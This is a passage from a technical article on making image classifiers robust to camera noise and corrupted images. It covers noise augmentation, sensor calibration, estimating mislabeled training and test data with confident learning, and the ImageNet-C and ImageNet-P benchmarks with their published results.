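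That conclusion comes from a narrow test. The augmentation was input dropout, which sets a random 10% of the input values to zero at each training step. It was tested only at this strength and on one network, AlexNet. It was also applied to every training image, so fine-tuning included no intact images.

Later work reached the opposite conclusion. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned ResNet-50 on batches that were half clean images and half images with added Gaussian noise. Accuracy on clean ImageNet barely changed, from 76.1% to 75.9%, while accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. Three of the fifteen corruptions in ImageNet-C are types of noise, which inflates the overall gain, but accuracy on the other twelve also rose, from 42.3% to 47.1%.

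The strength of the noise mattered a great deal. The best standard deviation was about 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is very heavy noise. Drawing the strength at random from five milder values gave almost the same overall accuracy, but accuracy on corruptions other than noise was only 45.2%.

Rusak and colleagues compared their method with earlier attempts that had found little benefit. One group used much stronger noise. Another added noise to every image, at a random strength between zero and a maximum, and trained a different network from scratch. These differences could plausibly explain the weaker results, although the comparison changes several things at once.

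Noise can also be added to only part of an image. *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation* (2019) reports that adding noise in patches improved accuracy on clean images and robustness to corruptions, including those other than noise. The gains were smaller for larger networks. In Rusak and colleagues' comparison on ResNet-50, the patch method reached 43.7% on the corruptions other than noise, while their own method reached 47.1%.

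Rodner and colleagues were right that training images should include the noise found in use, but a small share of noisy images can be enough. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, a ResNet-18 trained only on clean images labeled about 25% of test images correctly when salt-and-pepper noise covered 20% of their pixels. When 10 to 20% of the training images had the same noise, accuracy on the noisy test images was about 91%. Accuracy on clean images fell only from about 92% to 91%, even with higher shares of noisy training images. The experiment used tiny images and exactly the same type and strength of noise in training and testing, which is the most favourable case.

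### Calibrating a phone camera

To include the right noise, a developer needs to know what noise the camera produces, and with the camera at hand can measure it instead of relying on blind estimation. In *Dirty Pixels*, Diamond, Sitzmann and colleagues (2017) photographed a chart of grey patches with Nexus phones at several amplification settings and fitted the Poisson-Gaussian model to the results. They measured lens blur block by block with a second chart, because the lens blurs the edges of the frame more than the centre.

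They then simulated the Nexus 5 camera on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. They applied the blur to each photograph, added photon noise and read noise for a given light level, and cut off values outside the range from black to white. They tested Inception-v4, then one of the best classifiers. Its accuracy was 80.2% on the original photographs, 78.1% at a simulated 96 lux (lux measures the light falling on a scene), 71.3% at 12 lux and 45.5% at 3 lux. Accuracy at 3 lux fell to 19.7% when the blur from the edge of the frame was added.

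Diamond and colleagues compared several remedies. They fine-tuned the classifier on training images with the same simulated noise and blur, as Rodner and colleagues advised. They also cleaned the test images with standard algorithms, and they trained a noise-removal stage and the classifier together as one network. The table gives the percentage of correct labels.

| Method | 3 lux | 6 lux | 6 lux, edge blur |
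|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 45.5 | 63.6 | 37.7 |
| Best standard cleaning algorithm tested | 47.4 | 67.0 | 36.2 |
| Classifier fine-tuned on matching images | 64.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 |
| Cleaning stage and classifier trained together | 69.6 | 74.8 | 66.0 |

Matching the training images to the test images recovered more than half of the lost accuracy in all three conditions. Standard denoising helped little, and one popular algorithm, non-local means, removed fine detail along with the noise and reduced accuracy at 3 lux to 32.2%. The jointly trained stage left more noise but also more detail, which was evidently more useful to the classifier.

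Each fine-tuned model was trained for one known noise level and blur, whereas a phone in use constantly moves between light levels. The simulation also left out the colour filter over each photodiode and the demosaicing that follows. Because training and test images in this comparison went through the same simulation, any error in it affected both and would not show up in the scores.

### Calibration from a burst of photographs

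The simulation in *Dirty Pixels* treats each ImageNet photograph as a noise-free scene. Real training images already contain noise, which *Rawgment* (Yoshimura, Otsuka and colleagues, 2022) accounts for. Its method changes the brightness, colour and blur of raw training images, then corrects the noise before applying the camera's processing.

To calibrate a sensor, they photographed a chart with 24 colour patches at gains of 6, 12 and 24 decibels. Gain is the amplification applied to the sensor's signal, and 6 decibels roughly doubles it. At each gain they took two bursts of 100 images under different lighting. They sampled 24 × 24 pixels from every patch and computed each pixel's mean and variance over the 100 images in each burst, which gave 27,648 pairs per gain. Comparing each pixel with itself over time, rather than with its neighbours, avoids the slight differences in brightness that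 the lens creates across a patch.

For each gain $g$, they fitted a straight line through the pairs, using a procedure that ignores outliers:

$$\mathrm{Var}=a\mu+b,\qquad a=g\alpha,\qquad b=g^2\sigma_d^2+\sigma_r^2$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean pixel value and $\alpha$ is a sensor constant. The gain multiplies $\sigma_d$, which enters before the amplifier, but not $\sigma_r$, which enters after it. The lines explained about 98 to 99% of the variation in the measured variances. Comparing their slopes and intercepts across gains gives $\alpha$, $\sigma_d$ and $\sigma_r$, which the model can use to predict the noise at unmeasured gains. The intercepts fit this pattern almost perfectly, but this is a weak test because there were only three gains for two unknowns.

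### Adding only the missing noise

Suppose a sensor has $a=2$ and $b=20$. A training image with brightness 200 then has a noise variance of $2\cdot200+20=420$. To simulate a quarter of the light, a program multiplies every pixel by ¼. This reduces the brightness to 50 and multiplies the variance by the square of ¼, which gives $420/16=26.25$.

A real exposure with a quarter of the light would also have a brightness of 50, but its variance would be $2\cdot50+20=120$. The darkened image has a variance of only 26.25, so the program must add noise with a variance of $120-26.25=93.75$. If it added the full 120, as it would for a noise-free original, the total variance would be 146.25.

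For any remaining share of light $p$, the missing variance is

$$\underbrace{(ap\mu+b)}_{\text{real dark exposure}}-\underbrace{p^2(a\mu+b)}_{\text{already present}}=p(1-p)\,a\mu+(1-p^2)\,b$$

With the numbers above, the two terms on the right are 75 and 18.75. The next table applies the formula to other shares of light.

| Light remaining | Variance already present | Variance of a real exposure | Variance to add | Excess if the full amount is added |
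|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 105 | 220 | 115 | 48% |
| 1/4 | 26.25 | 120 | 93.75 | 22% |
| 1/10 | 4.2 | 60 | 55.8 | 7% |

The correction matters most for mild darkening. Yoshimura and colleagues also found this when they darkened their chart photographs and compared the noise with that of real exposures. Ignoring the existing noise made little difference after strong darkening but left a visible mismatch when they halved the contrast of bright images.

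Cameras often respond to poor light by raising the gain. If the gain changes by a factor $q$, the variance to add becomes

$$p(1-p)q^2\,a\mu+(1-p^2)q^2g^2\sigma_d^2+(1-p^2q^2)\,\sigma_r^2$$

Suppose 16 of the intercept's 20 units of variance come from noise before the amplifier and 4 from noise after it. With a quarter of the light and four times the gain, the brightness stays at 200. The three terms add 1,200, 240 and 0 to the total variance, which rises from 420 to 1,860, so the noise level roughly doubles.

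The formula needs the noise-free brightness $\mu$, which is unknown, so the program uses the recorded pixel value instead. The formula is linear in $\mu$, so errors in individual pixels cancel out on average. Brightening an image is harder because, for $p$ above 1 at unchanged gain, the missing variance is negative, and adding noise cannot reduce the variance.

Simulated blur needs a similar correction. Real motion blur mixes light from different parts of the scene before the sensor adds its noise, whereas blurring a finished raw image also averages the noise. If a program averages two neighbouring pixels that each have a noise variance of 420, the result has a variance of 210. A real blurred exposure would still have 420, so the program has to add noise with a variance of 210.

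### Detection in the dark

Yoshimura and colleagues tested the method on detecting people in images rather than classification. They trained a small detector on 18,880 raw images, mostly taken in normal light, and tested it on 2,800 images from extremely dark or high-contrast scenes, about half of them with strong camera shake. The scores below are average precision, in percent, which is higher when a detector finds more of the people, raises fewer false alarms and draws more accurate boxes around them.

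| Augmentation of brightness, colour and blur | Simplest processing | Tuned simple processing | Elaborate camera processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the camera's processing | 20.4 | – | 46.8 |
| Before processing, noise not corrected | 43.3 | 43.8 | – |
| Before processing, noise corrected | 45.3 | 48.3 | – |

The paper's main claim, that its method doubles accuracy, refers to a rise from 20.4 to 45.3. Nearly all of this gain came from altering images before processing, and correcting the noise added two points. The baseline was also weak because it used the simplest processing, a single brightness curve. Conventional augmentation after elaborate processing scored 46.8, 1.5 points below the new method's best result. With a larger detector pretrained on ImageNet, the gap was 0.4 points.

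A separate comparison, which used changes of brightness and colour but no blur, isolates the effect of subtracting existing noise. The subtraction raised the score from 43.5 to 44.6 with the simplest processing and from 47.7 to 48.1 with the tuned version. The paper gives no error ranges for these gains. The derivation is correct regardless, but on this evidence a developer should expect only a modest benefit from the subtraction.

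Noise-matched darkening may be more valuable for testing. In *Making the Discrete Continuous*, Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026) compared it with real darkness. They paired well-lit people in raw photographs from a Sony camera with people of similar size in real dark photographs. They then darkened each bright image to its partner's light level, either with realistic noise or by only scaling the pixels, and ran the same detector on all the images.

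The scores on images with realistic noise were closer to those on real dark photographs. For several measures, including the overall average, the error bars overlapped only when the noise was realistic. A gap remained on the strictest measures of box placement. The detector may have responded to a remaining difference in the images, but the annotators may also have drawn less accurate boxes on the dark photographs.

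After checking the simulation, Pais and colleagues used it to test the detector at light levels that are rare in real images. Fewer than 100 of the 9,650 people in the real test images had an average of under 100 electrons per pixel, and the detector had seemed about equally good at all light levels in those images. On simulated images with no increase in gain, its average precision fell from 30% at 1,000 electrons per pixel to 10% or less at 10, and it detected nobody below 3.5.

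### Calibration pixel by pixel

Both chart methods use one set of noise parameters for the whole sensor. Manufacturing differences make some pixels always read slightly high or low, an error called fixed-pattern noise. Because this error is constant, it does not add to a pixel's variance over time, so the burst method does not detect it.

Zeng (2025), in *PGRF*, calibrated a Sony A7S II pixel by pixel. The procedure uses three sets of frames: one of an evenly lit white surface, one with the lens covered at the shortest exposure, and one with the lens covered at a longer exposure. A pixel's mean over the short covered frames gives its constant error, and its variance over those frames gives its random circuit noise. The longer covered frames add noise from heat, which grows with exposure time. After calibration, the program generates noise separately for each pixel.

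Zeng used the simulated noise to train a network to clean dark raw images. Calibrating each pixel separately, instead of using one setting for the whole sensor, improved the cleaned images by 0.34 decibels (about 8% less squared error) when the exposure was 100 times too short, and by 0.13 decibels (about 3% less) when it was 200 times too short. Adding heat noise to the model helped more, by 0.66 and 0.93 decibels. Zeng did not test recognition, and a classifier that works on shrunken images may benefit even less.

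Researchers disagree about whether fixed-pattern noise still matters. Bhatt and Kaiser (2025), in *Closing the Real-to-Synthetic Gap with SNIC*, calibrated two Sony cameras and an iPhone 11 Pro and found it irrelevant in modern sensors. The disagreement may arise because Zeng's images need amplification by a factor of 100 or more, which makes tiny constant errors visible.

Bhatt and Kaiser also found that the iPhone smoothed uniform areas even in its raw files, with every optional processing feature turned off. This is a more serious problem with charts, because it left photographs of a blank surface with much less noise than photographs of textured scenes at the same settings. A developer who calibrated such a phone on a chart would simulate too little noise and overestimate how well a classifier performs in low light. Bhatt and Kaiser corrected their noise models with pairs of photographs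 of textured scenes. For a standard noise-removal program, this closed 54 to 64% of the gap between real noise and noise simulated from the manufacturer's figures.

Detailed calibration takes a lot of work to repeat. *Why Low-Light Cameras Go Color Blind* (2026) notes that it requires several frames at each ISO setting, and that an accurate fit in low light also depends on exposure time, sensor temperature, aperture and lens. Each new camera requires its own calibration and training data, and the network must be retrained. Zeng warns that a network trained on one camera's pixels may not work well on another's. The effort can be worthwhile for a factory with one fixed camera, but the developer of an app for hundreds of phone models would do better to start with the method of Rusak and colleagues, which needs no camera measurements, and calibrate a few common phones for testing.

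## Estimating wrong labels in a training set

A training set can have noisy labels as well as noisy pixels. If labelers marked some dogs as cats, a network trained on the set may learn the mistake, and correct answers count as errors on a test set with the same mistake. The noise profile for labels is a table with one row for each label and one column for each true class. Each cell holds the share of images with that label and true class, so a developer can see how often dogs are labeled "cat".

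Such a table describes the noise fully only if every image in a class has the same chance of receiving a given wrong label, which is called class-conditional noise. This assumption is a reasonable first approximation, because people confuse leopards with jaguars far more often than with bathtubs. If blurred photos of dogs are labeled as cats more often than sharp ones, the noise is instance-dependent, and the table shows only an average.

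Nobody knows the true classes in advance, so *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) estimates the table of true classes against given labels from the given labels and an ordinary classifier's predictions.

### Confident learning

The program first splits the data set into four parts. It trains a network on three of them, predicts the classes of the images in the fourth, and repeats this until every image has a prediction from a network that did not train on it. The program uses these out-of-sample predictions because a network can memorize the wrong label of a training image and then predict it with high confidence.

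The program then sets a confidence threshold for each class. The threshold $t_j$ is the average probability that the network gives to class $j$ over the set $X_j$ of images labeled $j$:

$$t_j=\frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x\in X_j}\hat p_j(x)$$

Take 100 images labeled cat and 100 labeled dog, and suppose the network always gives 0.9 to the class it favours and 0.1 to the other. It favours "cat" for 80 of the images labeled cat and for 5 of those labeled dog. The thresholds are

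$$t_{\text{cat}}=0.80\cdot0.9+0.20\cdot0.1=0.74,\qquad t_{\text{dog}}=0.95\cdot0.9+0.05\cdot0.1=0.86$$

An image counts as a cat if its probability for "cat" is at least 0.74, and as a dog if its probability for "dog" is at least 0.86. If an image passes several thresholds, the program picks the most probable of those classes. An image with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 passes neither, so the program leaves it out of the count. Separate thresholds correct for a network that is more confident about some classes than about others. Here all 200 images pass one threshold:

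| Label in the data set | Counted as cat | Counted as dog |
|---|---|---|
| cat | 80 | 20 |
| dog | 5 | 95 |

The last step is normalization. The program scales each row to the number of images with that label and divides by the size of the data set. Both rows already add up to 100, so the shares are 0.40 and 0.10 in the top row and 0.025 and 0.475 in the bottom row. The two cells with wrong labels add up to 12.5%. The columns contain 85 cats and 115 dogs, which gives the noise rates

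$$P(\text{label cat}\mid\text{dog})=\frac{20}{115}\approx17\%,\qquad P(\text{label dog}\mid\text{cat})=\frac{5}{85}\approx6\%$$

If the set had contained another 50 images labeled cat that passed neither threshold, the program would have scaled the top row up to 120 and 30. This scaling would have treated unclear images as mislabeled at the same rate as clear ones.

To decide which images to check first, a developer can rank them by the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other class. In the example, that margin is −0.8 for all 25 suspicious images.

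Northcutt and colleagues proved that the method finds all the wrong labels and no others if the noise is class-conditional, each predicted probability falls on the correct side of its threshold, and some further conditions hold. The probabilities can otherwise be inaccurate. Real networks put some probabilities on the wrong side. When the researchers changed 20% of the labels in CIFAR-10, the method found 86 to 88% of the wrong labels, but about a third of the labels it flagged were correct. Removing the flagged images before training still raised test accuracy from about 79% to 91%. This was a favourable test because the added noise was class-conditional, as the method assumes.

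On the ImageNet training set, the largest counts revealed problems with the list of classes. The program counted 645 images labeled "projectile" as missiles and 539 labeled "tub" as bathtubs, and it found that the swimsuit class "maillot" exists twice. Someone has to merge such classes or accept both answers, because checking individual images more carefully would not solve the problem.

### An audit of ten test sets

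*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) applied confident learning to ten widely used data sets, six of them with images. Five paid workers compared each flagged item with examples of the given class and of the class the network had predicted, then chose the given label, the predicted one, both or neither. An item counted as an error if fewer than three of the five chose the given label alone, so the errors included pictures that most workers thought showed both classes. For two very large sets, including QuickDraw, the workers checked only a sample of the flagged items.

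| Image set | Items flagged | Checked flags confirmed | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15% | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 275 | 20% | 0.54% |
| Caltech-256 | 2,360 | 19% | 1.54% |
| ImageNet (validation set) | 5,440 | 54% | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,235 | 26% | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw (doodles) | 6,825,383 | 75% | 10.12% |

Across the ten sets, the error rate averaged 3.3%, and the workers confirmed 51% of the flags. On four of the six image sets, though, they rejected roughly three quarters of the flags or more, so a developer who deleted every flagged image in those sets without checking would mostly delete correctly labeled images.

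The error rates are lower bounds, because the workers never saw unflagged items. To estimate the missed errors, experts reviewed 1,934 ImageNet images, spending about a minute on each instead of five seconds. They found problems with 41% of flagged images and 16% of unflagged ones. Since 89% of ImageNet images were unflagged, Northcutt and colleagues concluded that the true rate is closer to 20%.

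That figure depends on what counts as an error. In more than half of the unflagged problem cases, both suggested labels were correct because the image showed two things. *When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (2025) classes these as missing labels rather than wrong ones. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) used a later relabeling of the whole ImageNet validation set and counted a label as correct if the labeled object appeared anywhere in the image. By that definition, 11.1% of the labels are wrong.

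The label errors hardly affected the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but correcting them drastically changed the ranking on the 1,428 images for which the workers had agreed on a different label. NASNet-large, a large network, matched the original wrong labels most often but ranked 29th on the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a small network, rose from last to first, predicting 82% of the corrected labels compared with 66% for NASNet-large. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that larger networks learn the labelers' habitual mistakes, and they advise developers with very noisy data to consider smaller models.

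There are reasons to doubt that advice. One software library's version of ResNet-50 ranked second and another's ranked 28th, although both are the same size. The image selection may also have favoured some models, because an image was included only if the flagging network had suggested the label that the workers preferred. A repeat on CIFAR-10 had a similar outcome but used only 18 images. The evidence does support correcting the test labels before choosing between models with similar scores.

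### When the network's mistakes are systematic

Confident learning treats a network's confident prediction of a different class as a sign that the label is wrong. The 20 images labeled cat but counted as dogs could all be black cats, which the network regularly mistakes for dogs. The count table would be the same, and the program would still estimate that 17% of dogs are labeled "cat", when the true figure is zero. Collecting more images would not help if the network made the same mistake on them. False alarms in the audit included an airplane photographed from its own cockpit and a close-up of part of a sewing machine.

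The opposite failure occurs when the network has learned the labelers' mistakes. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed all 400,000 scanned pages in a standard collection for document classification and found about 10.5% of the labels to be wrong. Yet the best published model agrees with 98.8% of the test labels. If the test set has the same error rate as the whole collection, 1,000 test pages include about 105 wrong labels, but the model disagrees with only 12 labels. It must therefore reproduce at least 93 of the wrong ones, and checking its disagreements would find at most 12. A network can thus have high accuracy on the given labels and still be a poor error detector.

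Duplicates can make this worse. Larson and Leach found that 35.2% of the test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set. If two copies have the same wrong label and fall into different parts of the split, the network can memorize the label from one copy and repeat it for the other, which defeats the purpose of out-of-sample prediction. Developers can avoid this by removing duplicates first.

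Confident learning can overestimate or underestimate the error rate, even in controlled tests. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), it estimated 22.9% wrong labels where random changes had made 19.7% wrong, and 4.1% on a set of human labels where the true rate was 5.2%. Checking a random sample by hand gives an estimate that doesn't depend on a network. With 400 images and a true error rate of 12.5%, that estimate would usually be within about three percentage points of the true rate. If the rate is estimated by hand, confident learning is most useful for finding individual errors to correct.

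### Wrong labels from corrupted images

Poor image quality can cause wrong labels, since a person or program may not recognize what a blurred photograph shows. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) built a benchmark around this connection in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*. Their program corrupts a correctly labeled image, for instance with noise, blur or fog, and has several different classifiers label the result. It stores the average of their predicted probabilities. For methods that need a single label, it uses the label from one classifier picked at random.

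The benchmark has 90 settings. Of these, 45 use CIFAR-10, with 15 corruption types at three strengths that make between 8.3% and 75% of the labels wrong. Another 30 use MNIST digits, and 15 use a table of census-style records. The noise in every CIFAR-10 setting was instance-dependent, meaning that the chance of a particular wrong label varied between images of the same class.

The wrong labels are often concentrated in one class. Under medium Gaussian noise, the share of CIFAR-10 images labeled "frog" rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the images with that label showed frogs. A noisy image of a bird can look like a frog in vegetation. The class with the most errors depends on the corruption and the data set, and Islam and colleagues note that it might also change with a different group of classifiers.

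They then trained networks on the original, clean images with these wrong labels. For comparison, they used an older benchmark in which weak classifiers mislabel clean images. Co-Teaching and DivideMix are training methods designed for wrong labels. The table gives the percent accuracy on clean test images.

| Cause of the wrong labels | Share wrong | Ordinary training | Co-Teaching | DivideMix |
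|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak classifiers | 47.8 | 63.3 | 65.8 | 57.8 |
| Medium Gaussian noise | 49.2 | 60.6 | 44.9 | 45.8 |
| Severe loss of contrast | 47.3 | 59.1 | 42.8 | 45.2 |

With about the same share of wrong labels, ordinary training lost only a few points, while Co-Teaching lost more than 20. Both special methods assume that a network fits correct labels more easily than wrong ones, so they rely on the labels it fits well. Islam and colleagues attribute the failure partly to wrong labels that can look plausible on corrupted images, but that cannot be the whole explanation here, because these networks trained on clean images. The concentration of errors in one class seems a likelier cause, since a network can easily learn to predict "frog" too often.

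Islam and colleagues did not test confident learning, but these data violate its assumption of class-conditional noise. In the earlier example, suppose that 30 of the 115 dogs are in grainy photographs and that 15 of the 20 mislabeled dogs are among them. The error rate is then 50% for dogs in grainy photographs and about 6% for the others, but the table gives only the overall rate of 17%. A developer who has already estimated the noise in each image can group the images by noise level and check a sample of labels from each group.

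The benchmark's labels come from classifiers, so it is uncertain how well they represent human mistakes. The mildest settings came closest to the human votes in CIFAR-10H, which has about 50 votes per image. However, those people labeled the uncorrupted images, so their votes do not show how people would label images with heavy noise.

### What wrong labels do to a robustness score

When testers corrupt a test set, they normally keep its labels, so each wrong label affects the score at every corruption and strength. Let $e$ be the share of wrong labels and $E$ the model's true error rate. If the label errors are unrelated to the difficulty of the images, and the model never reproduces a wrong label, the measured error rate is

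$$E_{\text{measured}}=(1-e)\,E+e$$

Take a model with a true error of 10% on clean images and 40% on corrupted ones, and a baseline with 40% and 80%. With 6% wrong labels, the model's measured errors are 15.4% and 43.6%, and the baseline's are 43.6% and 81.2%. The corruption error changes from $40/80=0.50$ to $43.6/81.2=0.54$, so the model looks slightly closer to the baseline than it is. The relative corruption error stays the same, because the constant $e$ cancels out in each difference and the factor $1-e$ cancels out in the ratio:

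$$\frac{40-10}{80-40}=\frac{43.6-15.4}{81.2-43.6}=0.75$$

Real models reproduce some wrong labels. If corrupting an image makes a model stop reproducing a wrong label, measured accuracy falls even though the model's original answer was wrong.

Wrong labels do much more damage in benchmarks built from images that existing models get wrong. A correct answer is marked wrong when the label is wrong, so selecting these images also selects label errors. Guo tested 66 classifiers on the relabeled ImageNet validation set. All 66 were marked wrong on the same 1,892 images, and of those with a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label. Only 11% were correctly labeled pictures of a single object that no model recognized, which is what the designer of a hard benchmark wants.

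The share of wrong labels varies between published benchmarks. In ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. In ImageNet-A, a single annotator found about 10% of the labels wrong, which is no worse than in ImageNet itself. People had chosen the ImageNet-A images by picking clear, single-object ones from those the models had failed on.

Zero-shot classifiers match images to text labels without training on those classes. Guo compared the accuracy of 22 of them on ImageNet-Hard with the accuracy predicted from their scores on ordinary images. They scored 3.7 percentage points below the prediction with the original labels and 2.1 points above it with corrected labels. On the half of the benchmark with human corrections, however, they remained below the prediction, and the shortfall shrank only from 12.5 to 8.4 points. AI models corrected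 the other half, choosing among classes suggested partly by a model of the same type as those being tested, so the apparent advantage of zero-shot classifiers is doubtful.

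## ImageNet-C: fifteen simulated corruptions at five strengths

Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C in 2019. Unlike ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-A, it uses a program to degrade ordinary photographs, the 50,000 in ImageNet's validation set. Applying fifteen corruptions at five severities produces 75 degraded copies of each photograph, or 3.75 million images.

| Family | The fifteen corruptions | Extra corruption |
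|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise | Speckle noise (stronger in bright areas) |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter (rain or mud on the lens) |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transformation, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

Zoom blur imitates a camera moving quickly towards an object, and elastic transformation stretches or squeezes small regions of the image. Brightness counts as weather because it varies with daylight. Where possible, the program varies a corruption from image to image, for example by generating a different fog pattern for each photograph.

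Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the fifteen corruptions. In earlier experiments, fine-tuning a network on one distortion did not improve its performance on others, and training on one type of blur did not help even with other blurs. A high score after such training would therefore overstate how well a network handles unfamiliar corruptions. Researchers may train with other distortions, such as uniform noise, and with ordinary cropping and mirroring. They can use the four extra corruptions to tune a method without using the fifteen. The rule does not cover training distortions that resemble the test corruptions.

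The benchmark's files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with Gaussian noise also has slight compression artefacts. The project's documentation, as copied on Ecosyste.ms, recommends testing on these files rather than regenerating the corruptions, so that every model gets the same images.

### Three corruptions in code

The settings below come from YAMLE, a software library that includes an adapted copy of the released code. They apply to 224 × 224 pixel images, the usual ImageNet size, with pixel values between 0 and 1.

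For Gaussian noise, the program draws a random number for every pixel and colour, adds it, and cuts off values outside the permitted range:

$$x'=\mathrm{clip}(x+n,\,0,\,1),\qquad n\sim N(0,c^2)$$

The standard deviation $c$ is 0.08, 0.12, 0.18, 0.26 or 0.38, depending on the severity.

For defocus blur, the program replaces each pixel with the average over a disc around it, much as an out-of-focus lens spreads a point of light into a disc. The disc's radius is 3, 4, 6, 8 or 10 pixels, depending on severity. Ignoring a slight softening at the rim, the smallest disc covers 29 pixels and the largest 317. At severity 5 the disc is 21 pixels wide, almost a tenth of the image's width, so a bird's eye or beak can easily disappear.

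Fog takes more work. The program first generates a random cloud pattern $h$ with values from 0 to 1. It starts with a coarse grid, sets each midpoint to the average of its neighbours plus a random offset, and repeats this on finer and finer grids with smaller and smaller offsets. It then adds the cloud to the image with thickness $t$ and rescales the result, where $m$ is the image's highest pixel value:

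$$x'=(x+t\,h)\cdot\frac{m}{m+t}$$

For example, an image with $m=1$ might have a dark pixel of 0.2 and a bright one of 0.8, both under a part of the cloud where $h=0.5$. At severity 1, $t$ is 1.5 and the pixels become 0.38 and 0.62, which reduces the contrast between them from 0.60 to 0.24. At severity 5, $t$ is 3 and they become 0.425 and 0.575, which reduces the contrast to 0.15.

The fog is equally thick at severities 3 and 4, which differ only in texture. At higher severities, the offsets shrink more slowly from one grid to the next, which adds fine detail to the fog. The formula also does not include distance, so it fades a near tree as much as a far hill, whereas real fog would hide the hill more.

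### Small changes in ImageNet-P

Hendrycks and Dietterich compute flip probability from the image sequences in a companion benchmark, ImageNet-P. The sequences each have more than 30 frames and cover ten perturbations: Gaussian noise, shot noise, motion blur, zoom blur, snow, brightness, and small shifts, rotations, tilts and changes of scale. AlexNet's label under faint shot noise differed from its label for the clean image 30.1% of the time, while small steps in brightness changed the label only 4.9% of the time.

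A second score tracks the five most likely classes, for applications that show users several suggestions. The penalty is 2 points for swapping the first two classes and 1 point for replacing the fifth with the sixth.

ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P can rank networks differently. VGG-19 had a worse mCE than ResNet-18 on ImageNet-C (88.9 against 84.7) but a better flip rate on ImageNet-P (66.9 against 72.8). A developer who cares about steady labels in a video therefore cannot rely on mCE alone.

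### Results in 2019

The relative mCE rose from AlexNet to VGG-11 and VGG-19, which both scored 123, then fell to about AlexNet's level with ResNet-50. On average, corruption added about as much error to ResNet-50 as it had to AlexNet in 2012.

The corruptions vary widely around this average. The next table, calculated from Hendrycks and Dietterich's figures, shows how many percentage points each corruption added to the network's clean error, averaged over the five severities.

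| Corruption | Added to AlexNet's error | Added to ResNet-50's error |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 13 | 8 |
| Fog | 38 | 30 |
| Gaussian noise | 45 | 47 |
| Frosted glass | 39 | 49 |
| Elastic transformation | 21 | 31 |
| JPEG compression | 17 | 23 |

ResNet-50 coped better with fog and changes in brightness but worse with distortions of fine detail. Although its average performance barely changed, the difference would help a roadside camera and hurt an app for heavily compressed web images.

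DenseNet-121 made more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6% against 23.9%) but had a lower mCE (73.4 against 76.7) and a lower relative mCE (92.8 against 105.0), so a network could score better without being more accurate on clean images. Training ResNet-50 on extra images repainted in random artistic styles lowered its mCE to 69.3. Cleaning the test images with non-local means raised the standard ResNet-50's mCE to 82.1, probably because the algorithm removed fine detail even from images without noise. The same method had also made results worse in Diamond and colleagues' low-light tests.

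### Results since then

*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports an mCE of 66.5 for the same ResNet-50 design trained with a modern recipe that includes stronger augmentation. ConvNeXt-base, a network design from 2022, reaches 53.6. An older leaderboard in the project's documentation lists the same 53.6 for a ResNet-50 trained in 2020 with two augmentation methods, AugMix and DeepAugment. AugMix blends several randomly altered versions of each training image, and DeepAugment passes images through a second network while distorting that network's internal values.

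The last column of the next table estimates how many percentage points corruption adds to each network's error. Each estimate is the mCE times AlexNet's average error under corruption (78.9%), minus the clean error. The estimates are rough because they assume that a network improves on AlexNet by a similar factor for every corruption.

| Network and training | Clean error (%) | mCE | Error added by corruption (points) |
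|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100 | 35 |
| ResNet-50, standard | 23.9 | 76.7 | 37 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 19.3 | 66.5 | 33 |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 53.6 | 18 |
| ConvNeXt-base, modern recipe | 16.0 | 53.6 | 26 |
| ConvNeXt-base, Yang and colleagues' method | 17.1 | 50.7 | 23 |

Progress on robustness to corruption, which had stalled in 2019, has resumed. ConvNeXt-base loses noticeably less accuracy to corruption than AlexNet did, although it still mislabels roughly 42% of corrupted images. The 2020 ResNet-50 loses even less, despite its older design, so the choice of training images has mattered at least as much as the choice of network.

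Early in training, Yang and colleagues' own method keeps the half of the network's first-stage filters whose outputs change least when the input is corrupted, and replaces the rest with flipped or rearranged copies of that half. On ConvNeXt-base this lowered the mCE by 2.9 points but also lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points. They tested mostly mid-sized networks and left larger ones for later work.

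In December 2025, Siedel and colleagues claimed the best published results on small images, including 74.9% accuracy on the corrupted version of CIFAR-100. They trained a network on real and computer-generated photographs, and repainted some of each in the styles of 1,000 paintings. Repainting made the generated images much less realistic by the usual measure but more useful for training, probably because the network could no longer rely on unrealistic textures and had to learn shapes. They also added noise to training images but followed the benchmark's rule by leaving out every type of noise in the test sets.

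Image corruptions also affect large general-purpose models. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINOv2 families, all from before 2025. Each model converts an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that other programs can use to classify the image or estimate depth. They used nine perturbations from ImageNet-C, at strengths meant to reflect realistic image editing.

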